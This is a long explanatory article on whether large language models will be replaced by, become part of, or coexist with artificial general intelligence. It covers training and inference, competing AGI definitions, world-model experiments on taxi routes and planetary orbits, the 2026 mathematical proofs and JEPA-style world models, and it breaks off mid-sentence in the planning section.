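# Whether large language models will be displaced by artificial general intelligence or persist as tools alongside it

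## What the question means and the four possible outcomes

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. The leading AI systems of 2026 all run on LLMs. Several of the companies behind them are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do the full range of cognitive work that humans can. Researchers disagree about what would happen to LLMs if somebody built one. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that LLMs would never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the LLM developer Anthropic, told another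 audience there that AI models would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize within two years. The dispute is partly about the technology and partly a result of two vague terms, "AGI" and "displaced".

### How a large language model works

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. Given a stretch of text, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text of n tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

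p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, in which each token draws information from the others through a mechanism called attention. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun admits he is surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text. The finite vocabulary helps, because a network can give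 a probability to every possible next token, while nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video.

After this training, a network can continue texts but makes a poor assistant, so developers next use reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People can score answers by rating them. A computer can score programs by running them and mathematical proofs by checking them, which lets developers repeat the process on a very large scale. Through reinforcement learning, models also learn to write long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

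Running a trained model is called inference, and it produces text one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The weights don't change during inference. New information from a conversation is held only in that text and is lost afterwards unless a program saves it.

To make an agent out of an LLM, developers connect its output to tools. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run a program. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, for hundreds of steps if necessary. How well this works depends heavily on the software. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3,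 where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

As of December 2026, LLM-based systems can prove research-level mathematics, write software and operate a computer, but they are less dependable in long, loosely specified work. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI has also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports OpenAI's account that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, which OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex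 professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes as closer to real office procedure. Reliability is the weak point. 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. It also describes a small San Francisco shop managed by an AI system, which fell behind on the rent, approved leave blindly and lost $62,000 in four months.

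### What counts as AGI

No generally accepted test for AGI exists, and the definitions in circulation give different verdicts on the same model.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can" in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He included the rarest of these capabilities, finding a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or founding a new genre of art. He also required physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies. Under this definition, the mathematical record does little to show whether a model is AGI, since Hassabis wants breakthrough conjectures as well as proofs of conjectures that humans have posed. A model that handles only text and images could not qualify without a body to control.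 When Kantrowitz suggested that such a system would really be a superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual humans have done all these things with ordinary brains, so a machine that did them would only have matched humans.

LeCun objects to the word "general". He has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but he argues that human intelligence is a specialized product of evolution. He notes that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess, and that no learning system can efficiently learn more than a small share of all possible tasks. With LeCun as a co-author, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose a different goal: a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns something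 new. Hassabis has answered that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, and that in practice humans handle a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Both sides can be right, because one means what a brain could learn without limits and the other means what it learns within them. For the future of LLMs, the shift to measuring speed of learning matters more than the dispute over the word. By that measure, what a model can already do counts for less, and its fixed weights look like a handicap. The evidence on present models is mixed. In the ARC-AGI-3 environments, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which is fast learning. It also invented its own notation, but 虎嗅 reports that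 it could not carry that notation over to the next task.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 finds three conditions in this definition (breadth of work, better-than-human results and a high degree of autonomy) and notes that it doesn't require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. It doesn't require a particular design either, so an LLM-based agent could meet it just by becoming more reliable, and could still fail at many tasks because the definition covers only "most" valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess whether the condition has been met, because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing. Their objection is fair if the aim is to date AGI precisely, but it matters less here because a rough answer is enough. If agents of the current type came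 to do most paid work, few people would say that LLMs had failed to lead to AGI.

Some researchers hold that present models already qualify as AGI. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argue this in a comment in *Nature*. According to Johnson's summary for the university, they sort the evidence into three tiers, which are basic literacy and adequate conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and finally revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They judge that frontier LLMs pass the lower two tiers and think it unreasonable to ask for more, since nobody denies general intelligence to a person who has never revolutionized a science. They therefore do not require the kind of achievement that Hassabis makes a condition of AGI. They do not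 require a body either, and cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI even further back, to the first language models. He considers them general, though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts his view with those of two veterans of the field. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn, and Ben Goertzel finds that Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. If Agüera y Arcas and the San Diego group are right, LLMs are already AGI, so AGI cannot displace them. The practical question would remain, because a model that satisfies every reasonable definition of generality can still lose its place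 to a later design that learns faster or costs less.

### The four outcomes

Four outcomes cover most of what people in this debate expect or argue for.

| Outcome | What becomes of LLMs | Who holds it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | General systems use another design, and LLMs fall out of use | Yann LeCun, at least as to the other design | LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions in the real world |
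| Component | An LLM is one necessary part of a general system | Demis Hassabis | Large models are indispensable, but continual learning, memory and planning probably need one or two more breakthroughs |
| Continuation | LLMs, developed further, themselves become the general system | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks it has already happened | Predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters it can take on an open-ended range of tasks |
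| Coexistence | Separate LLMs stay in use as limited tools after general systems exist | Goldfeder and colleagues come nearest | With limited resources, a specialist beats a generalist at the specialist's own task |

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also belong with continuation, since both think models of the present kind will reach human level or are already passing it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, is closer to LeCun. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that he grants they are useful but sees them as a rehearsal for AGI.

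The line between component and continuation is blurred. Hassabis is sure that large models will be in the final system but unsure whether they will be "a key component or the only component". The line also depends on what counts as an LLM. LeCun says that a system which writes many candidate answers and uses a separate network to pick the best is no longer a pure LLM. By that standard, some current systems already fall outside continuation. Most users would still call them language models, and would call Astra with its adapter one too.

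The coexistence row is the weakest in the table. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do neither as well as a specialist. They don't say that LLMs would survive as such specialists, and today's LLMs are among the broadest generalists. The argument supports coexistence only if LLMs turn out to specialize in language, code or another narrow field. The paper also acknowledges that a general system might contain its own specialists. Such a system would not need outside ones.

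People often ask whether AGI will displace LLMs or leave them in use as tools, but this omits the component and continuation outcomes, in which LLMs neither disappear nor are limited to minor tasks. It also presents as alternatives two outcomes that can be compatible. Replacement, component and continuation are competing answers to the question of what the strongest system will consist of. Coexistence is about what else people will keep running, so it can accompany any of the three. Whether LLMs grew into AGI or a different design won, people could still use small, cheap LLMs to sort email. Only the second half of replacement, that LLMs fall out of use, contradicts coexistence, and LeCun's argument about the road to human-level intelligence does not establish that half.

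### Three meanings of "displaced"

LLMs could lose their place in three ways. The strongest system could use a different design, LLMs could stop making up most of the AI that people use (measured by users, requests or money), or people could stop using them altogether. None of these happens under continuation or, strictly speaking, under the component outcome, although users of such a system might never notice the language model inside it.

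A design can stay in use for years after newer ones surpass it. Convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small filters and which LeCun did much to develop, became the main method of image recognition around 2013. Within a few years they were running automatic emergency brakes in cars. Europe has since made such brakes mandatory, and LeCun credits them with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. In the early 2020s transformer-based designs achieved the best results on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of image recognition. Convolutional networks remained in use in cars, where a small, proven network that needs little computing power is good enough.

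In speech recognition, by contrast, older methods were replaced on phones almost as soon as research surpassed them. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every recognizer on mobile phones used a neural network. One likely reason for the difference is that speech recognizers are easier to replace. A company can change the recognizer on its own servers without outside approval, while a braking system has to pass safety approval and then stays in the car for the car's lifetime. Most people use LLMs through a provider's servers, so in this respect LLMs are more like speech recognizers than braking systems.

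## The argument that language models only find statistical patterns

If providers can replace LLMs as easily as phone makers replaced speech recognizers, the future of LLMs depends on whether their limits allow something better to replace them. Critics most often say that LLMs only find statistical patterns in text. On this view, a model learns which words tend to follow others but never learns what the words are about, and more training does not change that.

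### What the training objective requires

The first stage of training is a search for the weights θ that minimize the average penalty per token over a text of N tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Averaged over all the text that the same source could have produced, this loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second, the only part that training can reduce, is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero only if the two are identical.

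A model with no gap would predict as well as the preceding text allows. To predict the last line of a calculation, it would have to get the calculation right. This supports Agüera y Arcas's argument that mastering next-word prediction takes broad knowledge of the world. But the formula doesn't include how a network arrives at its probabilities, so a network that uses memorized phrases or rough rules of thumb has the same loss as one that uses a correct model of the subject if both give the same probabilities on the training text.

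Real networks never predict perfectly, and a network can come close while having learned little about the rules behind its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. A 99% score in such a game may therefore reflect no knowledge of the rules, although Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which allows exactly the legal moves in every position must have recovered them.

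A further weakness concerns transformers in particular. Older recurrent networks carry a memory of fixed size from one token to the next, so they have to condense what they have read. A transformer can look back at any earlier token whenever it needs to. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that it therefore has no need to form what they call a belief state, a summary bₜ of the text so far that is as useful for predicting the rest as the text itself:

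p(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | bₜ) = p(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ)

Someone who knows a city needs to remember only where they are and where they are going, whatever series of turns they have taken. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee that a language model learns to summarize what came before in this way.

All this applies to the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm maximizes the average score of whole answers, regardless of how often people have written a given sentence. A step that almost nobody would write becomes more likely if it leads to a correct proof. Calling a 2026 model a predictor of the most probable next word therefore leaves out much of its later training.

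### The versions of Chollet, Marcus and LeCun

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, argues that a trained network is like a curve fitted through its examples, reliable between them but not far from them. He concludes that LLMs interpolate within their training data and fail on anything really new. His remedy, proposed in 2019, was to judge intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience, and he built the first ARC test for that purpose, as Bakshi (2026) recounts in *What General Intelligence Requires*. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the claim that LLMs fail on new problems, though the score depends on the software around the model.

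The claim is also hard to define precisely. Texts vary along so many dimensions that a new one almost never lies literally between old ones, so "interpolation" has to mean something looser, such as recombining familiar parts. But if every recombination counts as interpolation, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect models to fail, since most human discoveries also recombine familiar parts.

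Gary Marcus objects that LLMs lack a reliable world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. Bakshi cites a 2019 version of this objection, in which Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that statistical pattern recognition is not enough for robust, compositional generalization, the ability to combine known parts reliably in new ways. If they are right, a model can perform impressively but will often be right for the wrong reasons and will fail when circumstances change. Researchers can test this prediction in small artificial worlds.

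LeCun objects to how LLMs produce answers. Classical AI programs solved new problems by searching, with one component proposing solutions and another checking them. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun argues that a pure LLM does neither and just writes one token after another. He adds that developers can train a model on the common questions but can never cover the endless variety of unusual ones, where a system that seemed brilliant turns out to lack some very basic notion. In lectures since 2023, he has also argued that errors compound, supporting this with a short calculation.

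### Whether errors compound

Suppose that each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that a single wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000. With e = 0.0001, it is about 0.90. For small e the result is close to exp(−en), so it depends mainly on the product of error rate and length. A model therefore needs a tenth of the error rate to write an answer ten times as long with the same reliability, but the formula by itself does not show that long answers must fail.

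Its assumptions are also doubtful, starting with the independence of errors. If a model makes no errors on half of all questions and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it answers about half of the 1,000-token questions correctly instead of almost none. For a given average, uneven error rates always raise the share of correct answers, because (1 − e)ⁿ is convex in e.

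The figures 虎嗅 reports for GPT-6 Astra suggest this kind of unevenness. If failures came at a constant rate, a model that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of almost four hours, but the reported figure is 70 minutes. Astra fails on short tasks more often, relative to long ones, than LeCun's formula predicts. We would expect this if Astra can't do some tasks at any length but can do others even when they are long.

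The formula also leaves out self-correction. If the model corrects a share c of its errors before they affect the answer, the probability becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, correcting 90% of errors raises the probability from 0.00004 to 0.37, and correcting 99% raises it to 0.90. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have a chance to make such corrections, because an error in the reasoning need not appear in the answer.

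When a computer can check answers, repeated attempts can make a model likely to succeed even if each attempt usually fails. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.99996, and the checker will identify the correct answer. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun calls this a very primitive form of search. He does not count systems that use it as pure LLMs, so his calculation applies only to a kind of system that developers have largely stopped relying on for difficult problems.

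Errors do compound, and how badly depends on training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict a planet's next position as a pair of continuous numbers. They showed it 50 points of an orbit and let it generate the next 50 from its own output. A tiny initial error grew so fast that the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added random noise to the positions in the training data, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong histories. With a moderate amount of noise, the generated orbits stayed much closer to the true ones.

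### Taxi routes

Researchers can best test whether a model has learned the mechanism behind its data when they know that mechanism exactly. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues used the streets of Manhattan, represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southeast. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after distances were altered to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks through the city.

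The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the routes that the first model produced for new pairs of points were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination ahead. A model with a correct map would allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this measure, where 1.00 is perfect, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors don't explain these faults, because routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate reconstruction.

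The experimenters tested the models with detours. At random moments, they replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's success rate fell from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and the chance of getting through 40 turns without a detour is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so almost every detour made the route fail, as LeCun's formula assumes. The random-walk model still completed 93% of its routes when detours came at half of all turns. It was much larger than the shortest-route model, but the model trained on disturbed shortest routes was equally large and failed as badly as the smaller one. The difference was in the training data, since efficient routes contain no examples of recovering from a bad turn.

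Teoh and colleagues at Microsoft Research repeated the random-walk experiment in 2025. They trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance had not leveled off after one pass. They also trained a version of the network with the added objective of predicting its own next internal state from its current state and the next token.

| Model | Same situation recognized | Routes completed with random detours at 75% of turns |
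|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0% |
| Random walks, one pass (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.50 | 74% |
| Random walks, six passes (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.65 | 85% |
| Six passes and the added objective (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.71 | 95% |
| True map | 1.00 | 100% |

Longer training removed some of the incoherence, and adding a training objective removed more, but neither produced a correct map. The added objective doesn't change the transformer or how it generates text. Its value for real language is less clear, because it raised the average score on common multiple-choice tests only from 58.8% to 59.2% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text.

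### Planetary orbits

A street map is a list of facts, and a critic could reasonably ask whether a model can learn something deeper, such as a law of nature. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses and the distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², and the same law applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated solar systems to test whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

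Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. A network that already represented the relevant quantities should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. An algorithm that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers was applied to its predictions and found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same algorithm found Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to the predictions of a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

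Vafa and colleagues anticipated the objection that the simulated orbits barely reveal a planet's mass, because a light planet follows almost the same path whatever it weighs. They included two force values from every test orbit in the extra training, so only the distance was left to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the recovered law was again nonsense.

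Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. When the researchers further trained a game-playing model to draw the current board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The model had kept as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move. Earlier training on game records still helped with another task, raising a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it judged which color had more tiles.

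Liu and colleagues, at Stanford, attribute much of the failure with orbits to the way coordinates were turned into tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighboring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn the geometry of space from scratch. In the original model, the best linear readout of position from the tokens' internal representations had an R² of only 0.86, too coarse to compute a distance from, let alone an inverse-square force. In small experiments, the remaining error of this internal map shrank with the amount of data D and grew with the number of bins V, roughly as D⁻¹·¹⁵ × V¹·³³, so doubling the number of bins takes more than twice the data to keep the error the same.

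They then switched to continuous coordinates and noisy training, and varied how many earlier positions the transformer could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), since two positions are enough to work out position and velocity, which are all that Newton's equation needs. The transformer can learn either description. But the researchers already knew Newton's law when they chose a window of two. A readout also shows only that information is present in the network. It doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. The reply shows that transformers can represent such laws, but it doesn't refute the finding that good prediction does not automatically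 lead to them.

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one with two. Ellipses suited the training objective better than Newton's law did, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. Newton's law becomes better only when the task changes, for example if a second star passes by.

These were small networks trained from scratch on one kind of data, whereas an LLM's training data also includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since replaced the models several times, so the result is weak evidence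 about LLMs in late 2026.

### The proofs of 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder to reconcile with the stronger versions of the argument. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had released in September.

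No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. If Chollet's claim means that LLMs cannot contribute to anything people haven't already worked out, it is false. Its defenders can reply that Claude recombined known techniques, and it may well have, but if recombination is enough for the most famous open problem in mathematics, being limited to it does not prevent LLMs from doing most of the work people do.

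The length of the proof is evidence against LeCun's calculation. To write 17 million lines in one pass with an even chance of making no mistake, a model would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines. Claude does not need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects invalid steps and the model can try again. LeCun could correctly describe this as search with a checker, but the checker is ordinary software that already existed, and an LLM still proposes the steps.

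Alpöge contributed substantially to the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he directed the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he might combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied a key suggestion toward the end. The proof is therefore evidence of what an LLM can do when an expert chooses the direction, but weaker evidence that an LLM could have chosen it.

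There is also no readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Formal proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, and nobody knows yet whether a short proof exists. It is therefore too early to treat this as a larger version of the orbit experiment, with a correct result but not the short explanation that a person would want.

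Success in mathematics affects Marcus's version of the argument least. The rules of mathematics are complete and explicit, and a computer can detect every violation, so success there does not show that a model has a reliable picture of an office, a hospital or a kitchen.

### Work without a checker

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on some of its own work, which is messier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

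In November Epoch tested six models, including newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

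This is close to what LeCun and Chollet would predict. A model that stops at its first attempt isn't searching, and one that reuses ideas is staying near its training data. The tendency to rate its own inferior work above better work matters even more, because generating a thousand answers helps little if the system can't distinguish good ones from bad. The contrast with mathematics also fits the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning has had much less feedback on research plans than on proofs, because a computer can score millions of attempted proofs, but scoring a research plan takes a person with time and judgment.

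The test does not show, however, that pattern finding is the cause of the shortfall. Employees know much about what their colleagues consider good work that is not in any task description, and a new hire without that knowledge might also fall short. The tasks come from a single organization, which sets the standard for passing. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. Two LLMs from the same month scored 17 points apart even though they score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmarks, which suggests that much of the shortfall depends on how a company trains its model.

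### What is left of the argument

A modest form of Marcus's argument still holds. Training a network to predict tokens does not guarantee that it forms a compact and correct model of whatever produced them, and a network without such a model can perform almost perfectly until conditions change. LeCun's point about unusual questions also holds, as does his point about search where no reliable checker exists. The proofs of 2026 refute the claims that LLMs can produce nothing new and that long outputs must fail.

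Even the surviving version of the argument does not establish that another design will replace LLMs. Any system that learns from data finds patterns, and Newton's law is a pattern in the motions of the planets. A case for replacement has to show that a different design finds better patterns, such as ones that hold more widely. The evidence on this is mixed. Vafa and colleagues ran their 2025 tests on five network designs, all trained to predict the next token. In a simple world where an agent moves along a line, the transformer was consistently the worst, and an older recurrent design did far better. In Othello all five did poorly, though the transformer was the best at treating identical boards alike. The remedies that worked in the Manhattan and solar-system experiments (more varied data, longer training, an added objective, a better representation of space) all kept the transformer. LeCun's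 proposal, JEPA, changes what a network predicts, and none of these experiments tested it.

The argument also doesn't establish that LLMs will end up as niche tools. The shortest-route model found the best way across Manhattan 97% of the time despite having an incoherent map, so it would navigate well when there were no roadworks. Customers pay for results, so the range of work that LLMs keep will depend on how often conditions change in that work, how much harm a failure does, and whether a person or program can catch it.

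## World models as the proposed replacement

LeCun wants to build AI systems around a world model, which would let them predict the results of an action before taking it. To train the world model, he proposes JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), in which a network predicts an abstract summary of missing or future data instead of the data itself. Researchers have tested JEPA on robots, in simulations and, more recently, on text.

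The term "world model" has more than one meaning. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes LeCun, who describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, writes that world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, including how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. A program that draws scenes fits Li's description, but a system can meet LeCun's without drawing anything. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term has come to stand for everything present AI lacks.

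### Why video is harder to predict than text

An LLM can assign a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite and fairly small. Even a small color image of 256 by 256 pixels can take about 10^473,000 different forms, too many for a network to give each its own probability. A network can instead output only its best guess, but if training penalizes squared error, that guess is the average of all the possible frames. When a ball may bounce left or right, the average shows two faint balls, which can't happen.

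There are also about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so the number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation. LLMs handle this by predicting one token at a time, and developers can do the same with video by cutting each frame into small squares and turning the squares into tokens. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that this doesn't work very well because much of the next frame cannot be worked out from the earlier ones. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. In terms of the training loss, video has far more entropy than text. The entropy alone does not stop a network from learning, but the network may be able to lower its loss more by imitating the texture of leaves than by predicting where a car is going.

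LeCun proposes world models that leave out what cannot be predicted, as scientists do. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules.

### How JEPA works

The best-known version for video is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and others developed at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the training, which has four steps:

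1. *Encode the context.* The software cuts a clip into blocks two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible part x into lists of numbers, or embeddings: sₓ = E(x).
2. *Encode the target.* A second encoder does the same for the complete clip y: s_y = Ē(y).
3. *Predict the target's encoding.* A smaller network, the predictor, receives sₓ and the positions Δ of the hidden blocks, and outputs its estimate of their embeddings: ŝ_y = P(Δ, sₓ).
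4. *Measure the error there.* Training adjusts E and P to reduce the difference |ŝ_y − s_y| for the hidden blocks.

JEPA does not turn its embeddings back into pixels, so the encoder can leave out details such as the position of every leaf. Training favors leaving them out because that makes the target easier to predict. The encoder and the predictor are both transformers, so replacing next-token prediction with JEPA would change what the network learns to predict but could keep the network design introduced in 2017.

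The method can fail in a way researchers call collapse. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input, the predictor can output them too, and the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing.

V-JEPA 2 avoids this by treating its two encoders differently. Training adjusts only the encoder of the visible blocks. The target encoder follows it slowly, with weights that are a running average of the other's past weights:

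θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, with m slightly below 1

Training therefore can't reduce the error by directly moving the target toward the prediction. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory behind it is thin, since it does not in general minimize any well-defined quantity. DINO-WM, another group's model, avoids the problem by using a pretrained image encoder and keeping it fixed, which limits the world model to what that encoder represents.

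Maes and colleagues add a penalty instead:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here z is a frame's embedding and ẑ is the predicted embedding. To compute SIGReg, the software projects a batch of embeddings Z onto 1,024 random directions and tests how closely the values along each direction follow a bell curve. An encoder that gives every frame the same embedding gets a large penalty, because its values along each direction are all identical. Only the weight λ needs careful tuning, whereas an earlier method that also trained the whole model from scratch had six such settings. Collapse can still happen. When Balestriero and LeCun later used SIGReg on text, 3 of 36 runs with the default weight collapsed, as did every run with a different weight. Limiting the size of the training steps prevented most of these collapses.

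### How a planner uses the model

A JEPA trained on video alone predicts what is missing from a clip. To choose actions, a system also has to predict what each action would change. Assran and colleagues kept their trained encoder fixed and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on top of it, using less than 62 hours of robot arm video. The predictor takes the current frame's embedding, the arm's position and a movement, and outputs the next frame's embedding.

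The user gives the robot a picture of the goal. The software encodes the current view as z₁ and the picture as z_g, and looks for the sequence of actions that minimizes the distance between the predicted final state and the goal:

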